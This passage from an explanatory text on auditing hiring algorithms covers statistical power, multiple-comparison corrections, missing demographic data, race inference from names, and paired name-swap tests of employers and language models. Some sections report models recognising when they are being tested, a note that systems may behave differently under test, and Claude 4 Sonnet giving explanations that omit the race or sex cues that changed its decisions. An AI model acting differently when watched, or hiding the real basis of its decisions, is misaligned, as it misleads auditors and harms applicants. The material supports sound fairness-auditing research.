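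Auditors can also calculate the smallest gap that their sample could reliably detect. With 100 men and 100 women, and half of the men selected, the test has 80 per cent power only if the true ratio of women's selection rate to men's is about 0.61 or lower. Finding no significant difference in such a sample is therefore weak evidence that there is no gap. Measures such as the false negative rate need even more applicants, because they are calculated only from the suitable ones. If 20 per cent of a group of 100 are suitable, the group's false negative rate is based on 20 people.

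*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audits of medical risk models, lists three explanations for an audit finding no gap: there is no gap, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. The result looks the same in each case. The researchers tested an audit procedure on artificial data covering 16 diseases and 15 ways of grouping patients. The size of the gap in error rates was only moderately correlated with how often it reached statistical significance (rank correlation 0.56). When they divided each gap by the smallest one the audit could detect for that grouping, the correlation rose to 0.78. The exact figures may not carry over to real patients or job applicants, but the dependence on group size will.

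### Testing many groups

A Local Law 144 audit with two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories contains 20 comparisons with a top group: one by sex, six by race or ethnicity and 13 by combinations of the two. If the tool were fair and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5 per cent level would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The comparisons overlap, so the true figure differs, but an auditor who runs 20 tests should still expect some false alarms.

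One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent limit by the number of tests. It makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged results that are false. Suppose the chain tests ten jobs. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank × 0.05/10:

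| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.2 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that job and every job above it. This gives four flags, compared with six without correction and two under Bonferroni. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and under some kinds of dependence. The lower counts of affected positions in the pymetrics study come from this correction.

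A company could abuse any such correction by adding comparisons it expects won't be flagged. If the chain added 30 jobs with high p-values, the limits would shrink to a quarter of their size and only one of the four flags would remain. The audit criteria should therefore fix the list of comparisons in advance.

### Small and intersecting groups

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many rejections it would take to show that a group is at a disadvantage. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections. If it rejects 90 per cent, even the rejection of every member is significant only in a group of at least 35. A tool that treated 35 people like everyone else would reject them all about 2.5 per cent of the time (0.9³⁵). An employer that interviews one applicant in ten could therefore reject every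 member of a group of 30 without the result being significant on this test.

For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method in place of the usual formula. The auditor starts with a neutral assumption about the selection rates, updates it with the observed counts, draws thousands of plausible pairs of rates and reports the middle 95 per cent of the differences. They use this method when fewer than 30 people were selected or rejected, either in the group or among everyone else. If 3 of 10 people in the group were selected, compared with 5 of 10 others, the group's selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 54 points lower to 21 points higher. The method describes this uncertainty more accurately, but it doesn't make up for having too little data.

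Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish Local Law 144's exclusion for groups below 2 per cent of the data, because it can exclude the people the law is meant to protect. Their census table for New York City divides residents into 16 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Eight of these groups, including men and women of two or more races, each fall below 2 per cent and together contain about 346,000 people.

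The exclusion can also remove large groups. In an audit of a million applicants, the law would let the auditor leave out a group of 19,000, which is more than enough to analyse. It makes more sense to publish every group's counts with an interval and to call the result inconclusive where necessary. However, publishing small counts can compromise privacy. If a table shows that none of four Pacific Islander men advanced, anyone who knows that one of them applied also knows that the tool rejected him.

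Samples of intersecting groups, such as Black women, are small because each added characteristic divides the data again, and auditors must also decide what to compare these groups with. Rahul, Jalihal and Shukla (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, define intersectional bias as treatment that differs from what one would predict from a person's separate identities. If being a woman and being Black each independently lower an applicant's chance of an interview by ten percentage points, Black women are 20 points behind white men. The two separate effects are enough to explain this gap, so it does not meet this definition, although many auditors would call it intersectional bias because it is larger than either effect alone.

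Rahul and colleagues instead fit a model in which the effects add up, then test how far each group departs from it. They conclude that separate effects can explain much of what audits report as intersectional bias, but leave a small part unexplained. They also planted interactions of known size in their datasets. After they corrected the usual criterion's statistical test, it detected only 32 per cent of these interactions.

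Whether a gap comes from an interaction or from two separate effects matters for finding its cause, but less for deciding whether there is adverse impact. A Black woman facing a 20-point gap is just as badly off either way. Interactions are harder to detect than separate effects. With 100 people in each of four groups and rates near 50 per cent, the standard error is about five points for the difference between men and women, and about ten for the interaction, which is a difference between two differences. The auditor would need four times as many people to measure the interaction as precisely.

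### Guarantees over many groups and over time

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers methods for examining many overlapping groups together. The auditor needs only a record of predictions and outcomes that the developer did not use to train the model. To *certify* groups, the auditor repeatedly resamples this record with replacement. Each time, the auditor scales the error in each group's estimated gap by group size, so that the smallest groups do not dominate, and notes the largest scaled error. The 95th percentile of these largest errors sets a margin for every group, and in large samples all the resulting bounds hold at once with 95 per cent probability.

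To *flag* groups, Cherian and Candès control the false discovery rate instead. They accept this weaker guarantee because they consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate of fairness. They tried the method on 6,781 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data, divided into 58 groups by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10 per cent. This takes account of the size of the gap, unlike a test for any difference. The method still gives weak guarantees for small groups.

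Other methods let auditors test data as they arrive. Repeating an ordinary z-test and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of wrongly flagging a fair tool rises from 5 to about 19 per cent. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) avoids this with an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that the tool treats two groups equally. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. An auditor can therefore check after every applicant and reject the claim if the money reaches that level. If data keep arriving, the test will eventually detect any real gap.

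*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a set tolerance, using a limited number of queries to the system. The result was often inconclusive when the gap was close to the tolerance. This is hard to avoid with any method. For example, if half of the men advance, it takes roughly 125,000 people in each group to distinguish a true impact ratio of 0.79 from 0.80 with 80 per cent power.

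### When race or sex is unknown

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows which group each applicant belongs to. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 bias audits published under Local Law 144 and found that 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Confidence intervals do not account for the error this can cause. If people who withhold their race have different results from those who state it, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

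Demographic data may be missing because applicants declined to give it or because nobody asked them for it. Bommasani and colleagues note that employers decided whether pymetrics could collect this data, and that some employers may already have collected it themselves. In those cases, an auditor might get the data from the employer's files.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing data could move each published ratio. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *b* were selected, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group. The group's rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and the tool rejected every one, and highest if all *x* belong to it and the tool selected every one:

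**b / (a + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (b + x) / (a + x)**

Dividing both ends of the range for a group's selection rate by the top group's rate gives the bounds on its impact ratio. For example, if 45 of a group's 100 known applicants were selected and the top group's rate is 0.5, the reported ratio is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. Another 50 applicants have unknown demographics. If they all belong to the group and none were selected, the group's rate is 45/150 = 0.30 and the ratio is 0.6. If they all belong to the group and all were selected, the rate is 95/150 = 0.63 and the ratio is 1.27. The group could therefore have a serious disadvantage or a clear advantage.

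Across the audits that disclosed how many people had missing demographic data, 70 per cent of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. This figure rests on an extreme assumption, since the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. Gerchick and colleagues therefore also tried dividing them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. If the group in the example made up 40 per cent of known applicants, it would get 20 of the 50 unknown ones, and the lower bound would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. Under this milder assumption, 28 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The researchers doubt that it holds in practice, because earlier work suggested to them that missing data do not usually follow the pattern of known data.

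Both percentages show what is possible rather than what is likely, and they include ratios that were already below 0.8. They are evidence that many audits could not settle the question, but they don't measure how many tools are biased. The true worst case is slightly worse than the bounds, which hold the top group's rate fixed. If that group had 100 known applicants, and some of the unknown applicants were successful members of it, the ratio in the example could fall to 0.59.

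Auditors can often narrow the range easily. The tool also scored the applicants whose group is unknown, so the company knows how many of them it selected. Suppose it selected 20 of the 50. At worst, only the 30 rejected applicants belong to the group, and its rate is 45/130. At best, only the 20 selected applicants belong to it, and its rate is 65/120. The ratio lies between 0.69 and 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report results for people who did not disclose their group, which would let readers do this calculation.

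The US government is moving to collect less demographic data from employers. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reported that the EEOC had voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the yearly reports on staff race and sex that employers with at least 100 workers must file. These reports cover employees, not applicants, so the change would not directly remove the data that auditors use. But Local Law 144 takes its demographic categories from the same reports, and employers would have one less reason to keep such records.

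### Inferring race from names and addresses

When nobody has recorded applicants' race, analysts can estimate it. The most common method in the United States is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

**P(race, given surname and place) ∝ P(surname, given race) × P(race, given place)**

Suppose 2 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 white people have a certain surname, and an area is 40 per cent Black and 60 per cent white. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the area gives 0.0008 for Black people and 0.0006 for white people. The first figure is 57 per cent of the total, so a person with that surname in that area has a 57 per cent chance of being Black. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), someone called Diaz in one California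 postcode has an 81 per cent chance of being Hispanic and a 13 per cent chance of being white.

The method assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This is doubtful for a category as broad as "Asian", which includes people of Indian, Korean and Filipino origin. The method also depends on the quality of the census. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names. Even so, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method's probabilities are generally accurate.

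Accurate probabilities can still give a badly wrong impact ratio. Suppose 1,000 people from one area apply to the supermarket chain, and all of them are either Black or white. Half have surname A, which gives an 80 per cent chance of being Black, and half have surname B, which gives a 20 per cent chance. These probabilities are exactly right. The screener selects 40 per cent of Black applicants and 60 per cent of white applicants, so the true ratio is 0.67.

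The auditor sees only that 44 per cent of people with surname A and 56 per cent of people with surname B advanced. A common approach counts each person with surname A as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one, and the reverse for B. This gives rates of 46.4 per cent for Black applicants and 53.6 per cent for white applicants, a ratio of 0.87. The estimated ratio passes the four-fifths rule although the true ratio clearly fails it, because the method includes the results of some white applicants in the Black rate when they share a surname with Black applicants.

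McCartan and colleagues found a large error of this kind in North Carolina's voter records, which include self-reported race. The true gap between Black and white voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points, but the standard method estimated it at 24.1. Assigning each person to a single race doesn't solve the problem, and can lead to either overestimates or underestimates.

Their own method, BIRDiE, assumes that a surname has no bearing on the outcome once race, place and other recorded characteristics are known. In the supermarket example, the auditor can write one equation for each surname, where B and W are the selection rates for Black and white applicants: 0.8B + 0.2W = 0.44 and 0.2B + 0.8W = 0.56. Solving them gives the true rates, 0.40 and 0.60. Real data contain thousands of surnames and few racial categories, so the researchers instead fit a statistical model,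 which estimated the North Carolina gap at 48.5 points.

The new assumption fails if the tool reacts to names, which a bias auditor may be testing for. The standard method can handle that case, and McCartan and colleagues consider it appropriate for algorithms as long as the estimate of race uses all the information that the algorithm uses. That might be feasible for a simple scoring formula, but it is harder for a screener that reads whole résumés, because no census table gives the racial make-up of people who mention a particular hobby or college.

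Privacy law makes the problem harder. McCartan and colleagues point out that some laws, such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbid organisations to collect data on race while requiring them to treat races fairly. The European Union also tightly restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. Such rules hinder deliberate discrimination by lenders and employers, but they also make unintended discrimination harder to detect. Inferring race avoids asking people, but it still attaches a guess to each person's name without their agreement. DCWP's published answers forbid inference in Local Law 144 audits. It is safer for applicants to answer voluntarily and for the auditor to keep the answers separately, out of recruiters' reach, and publish only group totals.

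### What the audit report should state

A reader can judge whether the evidence is sufficient if the report gives:

- the number of applicants and the number selected in every group, including groups left out of the ratios and people whose group is unknown;
- a confidence interval for each ratio, and the smallest gap that the audit had a good chance of detecting;
- every comparison the auditor made, whether the auditor planned it beforehand, and any correction for multiple tests;
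- when data collection stopped and why, since an auditor who stops at a convenient moment can influence the result;
- how the auditor learned each person's group, and how far missing data could move each ratio;
- the rule for deciding between a pass, a fail and an inconclusive result.

Local Law 144 requires the counts for groups and for unknown applicants, but not the intervals, the power calculation or the bounds. For the supermarket chain, if another 30 applicants had not stated their sex and 12 of them had advanced, a sufficient entry could be quite short:

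> Women advanced at 0.80 times the men's rate (40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men; 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.09). We planned this comparison in advance. Another 30 applicants, of whom 12 advanced, did not have their sex recorded. If the men's rate is held fixed, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.93, depending on which of these applicants were women, before allowing for chance. The audit had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true ratio was between 0.61 and 1. The finding is inconclusive.

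## Tests that change only a name or another group signal

An auditor who does not know applicants' race or sex can assign it in a *paired test*. The auditor submits two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compares the decisions. No demographic data are missing, because the auditor chose the names, and the sample can be as large as the budget allows. A paired test can also show that the signal itself changed the decision, whereas a low impact ratio may reflect real differences between the applicants.

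### How a paired test works

An auditor who wanted to test the supermarket chain's screener for sex bias could proceed like this:

1. Choose the signal. The auditor lists first names that nearly always belong to men or to women, and checks that the software links each name to the intended sex.
2. Hold the rest fixed. The auditor takes 400 real résumés, removes names, titles and pronouns, and makes two copies of each. One copy gets a man's first name and the other a woman's, with the same surname.
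3. Randomise. Chance decides which names go on which résumé and which copy the screener processes first.
4. Compare the two decisions in each pair, using the chain's own cutoff of 60.
5. Calculate the average difference.

Suppose both copies advance in 150 pairs and neither advances in 220. In 20 pairs only the man's copy advances, and in 10 only the woman's. These 30 pairs decide the result. If b and c are the numbers of pairs in which only the man's or only the woman's copy advances, and n is the number of pairs, then:

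**average difference = (b − c)/n = (20 − 10)/400 = 2.5 percentage points**

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired decisions, also uses only b and c. Its statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), which here is 81/30, or 2.7. This is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level, so chance could explain the gap.

A sensible control is to swap one man's name for another man's. If that also changes the decision in about 30 of 400 pairs, the screener is erratic, and the changed decisions alone are not a sign of sex bias.

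### Field experiments on employers

Researchers developed the method to test people. Bertrand and Mullainathan made it famous in 2004 with a study that answered more than 1,300 job advertisements using distinctively Black and white names. In a much larger experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters applied for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Bommasani and colleagues later compared this experiment with the pymetrics data, and it is now the model for many tests of software.

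For each company, the researchers picked up to 125 vacancies, each in a different county. They sent most vacancies eight applications, in pairs a day or two apart. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90 per cent of the people with it were of one race. Adding surnames gave about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex. The researchers assigned ages, work histories and other details at random, and recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

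Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. With 83,643 applications, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap of 2.1 percentage points. Yet the gap would pass the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of the two rates is 0.92, above the threshold of 0.8.

The average also hides large differences between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating while limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. Men and women had about the same contact rate overall because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Averaging over several language models can hide bias in the same way.

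### Paired tests of language models

A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, so field researchers vary the rest of the application and rely on randomisation to even out the differences. An auditor testing a language model can start a new session for each request and submit résumés that are identical except for the name, without deceiving anyone.

In an early example, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used applications from 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. They changed the names, titles and pronouns in each application to make eight versions, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities at random, in case the original revealed the applicant's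 race or sex. Eight models then rated each applicant from 1 to 5. The models gave women moderately higher ratings than men, and generally gave Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher ratings than white applicants.

Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time. Without such a check, an auditor who finds no gap can't tell whether the model treats the groups alike or doesn't connect the names with the groups.

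Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on a design closer to the field experiment. They matched invented applicants to 6,006 real job postings, with four Black–white pairs for each posting, and instructed the models to answer yes or no to a phone interview. Each model therefore judged 24,024 pairs. Results for five of the models show the range:

| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Sex gap (percentage points) |
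|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, had almost the same race gap as the employers in the field experiment. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

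Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align later models reversed the bias. That may be right, but their only earlier model was GPT-3.5, which Gaebler and colleagues had found to favour women and minorities. The two teams used different versions of GPT-3.5, and one asked for ratings of full teaching applications while the other asked for a yes or no on short profiles. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Other findings also conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names, and another in which hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants.

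A preregistered study of more recent models found almost no differences between groups. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, and shortlisting rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

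This is good evidence that the average effect was small under the study's conditions, but those conditions were narrow. The hiring test used 12 résumés, each with 40 pairs of names. A name can change a shortlisting decision only when the applicant is close to the cutoff. If few of the 12 résumés were close to it, the test had little chance of finding an effect on shortlisting.

### Why the prompt and the task matter

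Bias can appear when an auditor adds details that a real employer would include. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found gaps between groups close to zero with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then kept those instructions and added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no.

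The gaps in those three models disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, but a gap returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Across all the tests, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. Removing Meta's statements about diversity, which had seemed a likely cause, made little difference.

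The researchers also could not find the bias by reading the models' explanations. In one test, they examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and none of the explanations mentioned either. An auditor therefore has to compare decisions, and should do so with the employer's actual prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts named no employer and set no quota, so their result does not show how the newer models would behave with those details.

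The measured effect also depends on the form of the model's answer. A score records small differences that a yes-or-no decision hides, while a forced choice between two people can magnify them. If a model scores one name a hundredth of a point higher than another, the difference may not affect any applicant near a whole-number cutoff, but the same preference could decide every pair when the model must choose one person.

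Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, show that forced choices can mislead. They created 620 résumés from 20 originals by changing only a section on community activities and interests, and gave them to nine openly available models. When the models had to choose between two résumés, those signalling other ethnic groups appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of the Anglo comparison group. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94 per cent of the time. In most of the forced choices, the models had picked whichever résumé came first.

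Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and it is spurious as a measure of how the models value different groups. But an employer with one interview slot may ask a model to choose between two similar people, and an applicant who loses a tie still misses the interview. The auditor should use a forced choice if the employer does, and show each pair in both orders.

Ranking has similar problems. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four résumés that differed only in the name, the models tied them every time. The models also tied résumés that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show anything specific about race. The researchers then mixed résumés of different quality to disguise the test. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a rank on average, which is at least about as large as any effect of race or sex.

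Disguise may also matter because models can often identify a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what a request was for, the models described 89 per cent of the undisguised race comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2 per cent of the disguised ones. The undisguised tests also used identical résumés, so it is unclear whether recognising the test affected the rankings.

### Names are only one signal

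*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of signalling race: a name, African American dialect, earlier conversations with the user, and a direct statement such as "User is a Black male". The study sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2.

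Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, but dialect and direct statements of race often produced one. GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users with some signals and white users with others. The researchers also measured how similarly two signals changed the answers across prompts, using correlations, where 1 means an identical pattern. The pattern depended more on how the prompt conveyed race than on which race it conveyed. The correlation averaged 0.98 between signals of the same type for different races, and 0.66 between different types of signal for the same race.

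These were requests for advice, not job applications, but a screener that reads cover letters will also encounter dialect and direct statements. A test that changes only names can't rule out bias in how the screener responds to either.

### How much repetition a result needs

Testing the same application under two names requires fewer applications than comparing two separate sets. In Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing the name changed the decision in 5.8 per cent of pairs. At that rate, about 1,000 independent pairs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 percentage points. With two separate sets of applications and the contact rates in the field experiment, the same chance of detecting that gap would require about 6,500 applications in each set.

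An auditor who submits the same two résumés a thousand times does not have a thousand independent tests, and learns very little about other résumés. Gao and colleagues accounted for dependence between tests by treating the four pairs for each job posting as a cluster. Auditors also need a variety of names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another study of résumé screening, uses 40 first names for each of eight groups so that one unusual name can't determine a group's result.

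Repeating the same request, by contrast, measures how much the model's answers vary when nothing has changed. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that auditors can mistake this variation for bias, especially if they compare the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups with the gap between just two. Chance alone tends to produce a wider gap when there are more groups.

Even careful researchers can get the pairing wrong. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black names seemed to fall 0.32 points behind white names. They then found that their schedule had put the Black names on weaker résumés. When they compared names on the same résumés, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

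They also tested their method by adding artificial gaps to the data. It measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Every auditor who reports finding no bias should run a check like this. A gap deserves more confidence if it persists across several hundred varied résumés, many names, both presentation orders and a few rewordings of the prompt. A gap that appears with only one wording is evidence about that wording, and still matters if the employer uses it.

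### Whether race or sex can change on its own

Some critics object to the idea behind the test. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) states that idea as a question: would a person have received better treatment "had their race and only their race been different"? An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that the computer scientist Judea Pearl took a similar question from a US court decision on employment discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the question rests on a mistake about what race is. The argument runs roughly as follows:

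1. On the usual account, a paired test detects discrimination by changing an applicant's race and nothing else.
2. This requires race to be separable from everything else about the applicant that matters to the decision.
3. Race is a social category. It consists of the history, institutions and beliefs that give signs such as skin colour or a name their meaning, and not just of the signs.
4. A sign of race therefore changes what the rest of the application means to the person reading it.
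5. So two identically worded résumés with different names do not describe the same applicant with a different race, and there is no effect of "race alone" for the test to measure.

A high school diploma illustrates the fourth premise. Because segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, an employer may assume that a Black applicant's diploma represents a poorer education. The researcher could name a well-regarded, mostly white school on both résumés, but the employer might then make other assumptions about the Black applicant. The choice of school depends on knowledge of how race works in that society and a view of what employers may fairly consider.

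*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a parallel argument about sex, similar to the earlier example of the algorithm that favours mathematics graduates.

The most common reply is to drop the claim that the test changes anyone's race. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* credits Greiner and Rubin with proposing that the test changes only the decision-maker's *perception* of race. For software, the reply can be simpler, because the auditor replaces one string of text with another and observes whether the output changes. This experiment is well defined whatever race is, and it doesn't need the second premise.

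Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that the perception of race is hard to isolate. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where people watch a woman wave a stick and mutter. If she wears a pointed hat, they see her casting a spell, so the hat changes what they think she is doing as well as who they think she is. Similarly, distinctively Black names can prompt beliefs about an applicant's income or criminal record. Researchers have to decide whether those beliefs are part of the effect of perceived race or a distortion to remove, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this decision depends partly on a moral view of which applicants deserve the same treatment.

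The researchers who studied language models had to decide how to treat applicants' colleges. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the colleges so that only names, titles and pronouns would signal group membership. Karvonen and Marks used colleges as the signal, adding an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white university to otherwise anonymous résumés. Several models favoured the candidates linked to historically Black colleges. Both designs are reasonable, but they test different things, and the researchers could not have used a statistical rule to choose between them.

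The objection succeeds against anyone who claims to have measured the effect of race alone. It is much weaker against an audit whose criterion is "Changing the applicant's name must not change who gets an interview". That criterion includes a moral judgement, as audit criteria generally do, but an auditor can check it without settling what race is. Kohler-Hausmann herself holds that paired tests can be evidence of discrimination, because people already believe that applicants with the credentials used in the test should get the same response.

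### Names also signal class

Parents' income and education vary between names, so a gap between Black and white names could partly be a response to class. Kline and colleagues checked whether employers' contact rates varied between first names within the same race and sex, as they might if employers were reacting to family background. They found no significant variation, and got the same result for surnames.

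This makes class a less likely explanation, but does not exclude it. If employers associated all the distinctively Black names with poverty, comparing those names with one another would not reveal it. The problem also differs between groups. *AgentFairBench* reports that names fail to isolate race for Hispanic applicants. An auditor can choose names from similar social backgrounds, or add a signal of class and vary it independently of the name. But distinctively Black names that suggest wealth may be rare, and results for them may not apply to most Black applicants.

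### Disparate treatment and adverse impact

A reliable gap in a paired test is direct evidence of disparate treatment in the everyday sense, because the applications differed only in the signal. This is true of gaps in either direction, including the recent ones in favour of Black and female candidates. Kline and colleagues think an employer who responds to perceived race or sex has nominally broken US civil rights law, but they think it unclear whether such statistics would be enough to win a case.

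Finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding one, because bias may still arise from another signal or at another stage. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 field studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of the studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and these found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

A paired test can also miss adverse impact completely, because it holds fixed the features that may cause it. In the earlier example of a parser that misread résumés with career breaks, women reached the interview stage at 0.78 times the men's rate. Putting a man's name on one of the misread résumés would not have restored the missing job. Both résumés in each pair would have received the same decision, so the average difference would have been zero.

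Removing names from real applications does not solve this problem. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex, the impact ratios hardly changed, and a statistical model could still predict both quite accurately from the remaining text. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, models identified the intended ethnic group 76 per cent of the time from descriptions of activities and interests, although every résumé listed English as the only language. This shows that a screener could infer ethnicity, but not that its scores would depend on it. When the models scored the same résumés for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

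The two kinds of test can give opposite results. In Gaebler and colleagues' paired test, GPT-3.5 gave higher ratings to applications with minority names. But when it rated the real applications, white applicants more often scored a 4 or 5, which the researchers counted as a pass. The sample was too small to measure that gap precisely, and the gap may reflect differences in qualifications, which the paired test removed by design.

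## The auditor's access and independence

Anyone who can submit résumés to a screener and see its decisions can run a paired test. An auditor needs records of real applicants to calculate an impact ratio, and may need the training data or the model itself to explain a gap. The company controls all of these. Readers of an audit therefore need to know what the company let the auditor see and whether the auditor was free to report it.

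### What each level of access can support

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast black-box access with two stronger kinds. White-box access opens up the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation, the company's own test results and details of how customers use the system. For a bias audit, it helps to treat records of real decisions as a separate level:

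| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the tool | Whether changing a name changes the decision, for the kinds of résumé tested | Selection rates among real applicants, and the reasons for a gap |
| Records of real decisions and outcomes | Impact ratios, and error rates if the records include outcomes | Whether group membership or something else caused a gap |
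| Training data and documents | Likely sources of bias, and what the developer did about them | How the finished tool behaves |
| The model's internals | Whether the model encodes group membership, with some evidence on how it uses it | The effects of recruiters, cutoffs and the applicant pool |

Cen and Alur regard querying as the minimum because it produces evidence about the actual tool. An auditor can do it before anyone uses the tool on real applicants, and can repeat the test after the vendor changes the model. But no finite number of queries can rule out every failure. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of résumés, drawn at random from the supermarket chain's applications, and the name never changes the decision. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that the name would matter for fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such applications, but has learned little about résumés unlike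 those in the sample. A system may also behave differently during a test, and evidence from deployment guards against this.

Cen and Alur doubt that auditors need more than black-box access for Local Law 144, because the law concerns results, and selection rates are easy to estimate. Their argument holds only if the auditor already knows what kinds of applicants the tool receives. If a vendor allows unlimited queries but withholds its records, the auditor cannot calculate a meaningful impact ratio.

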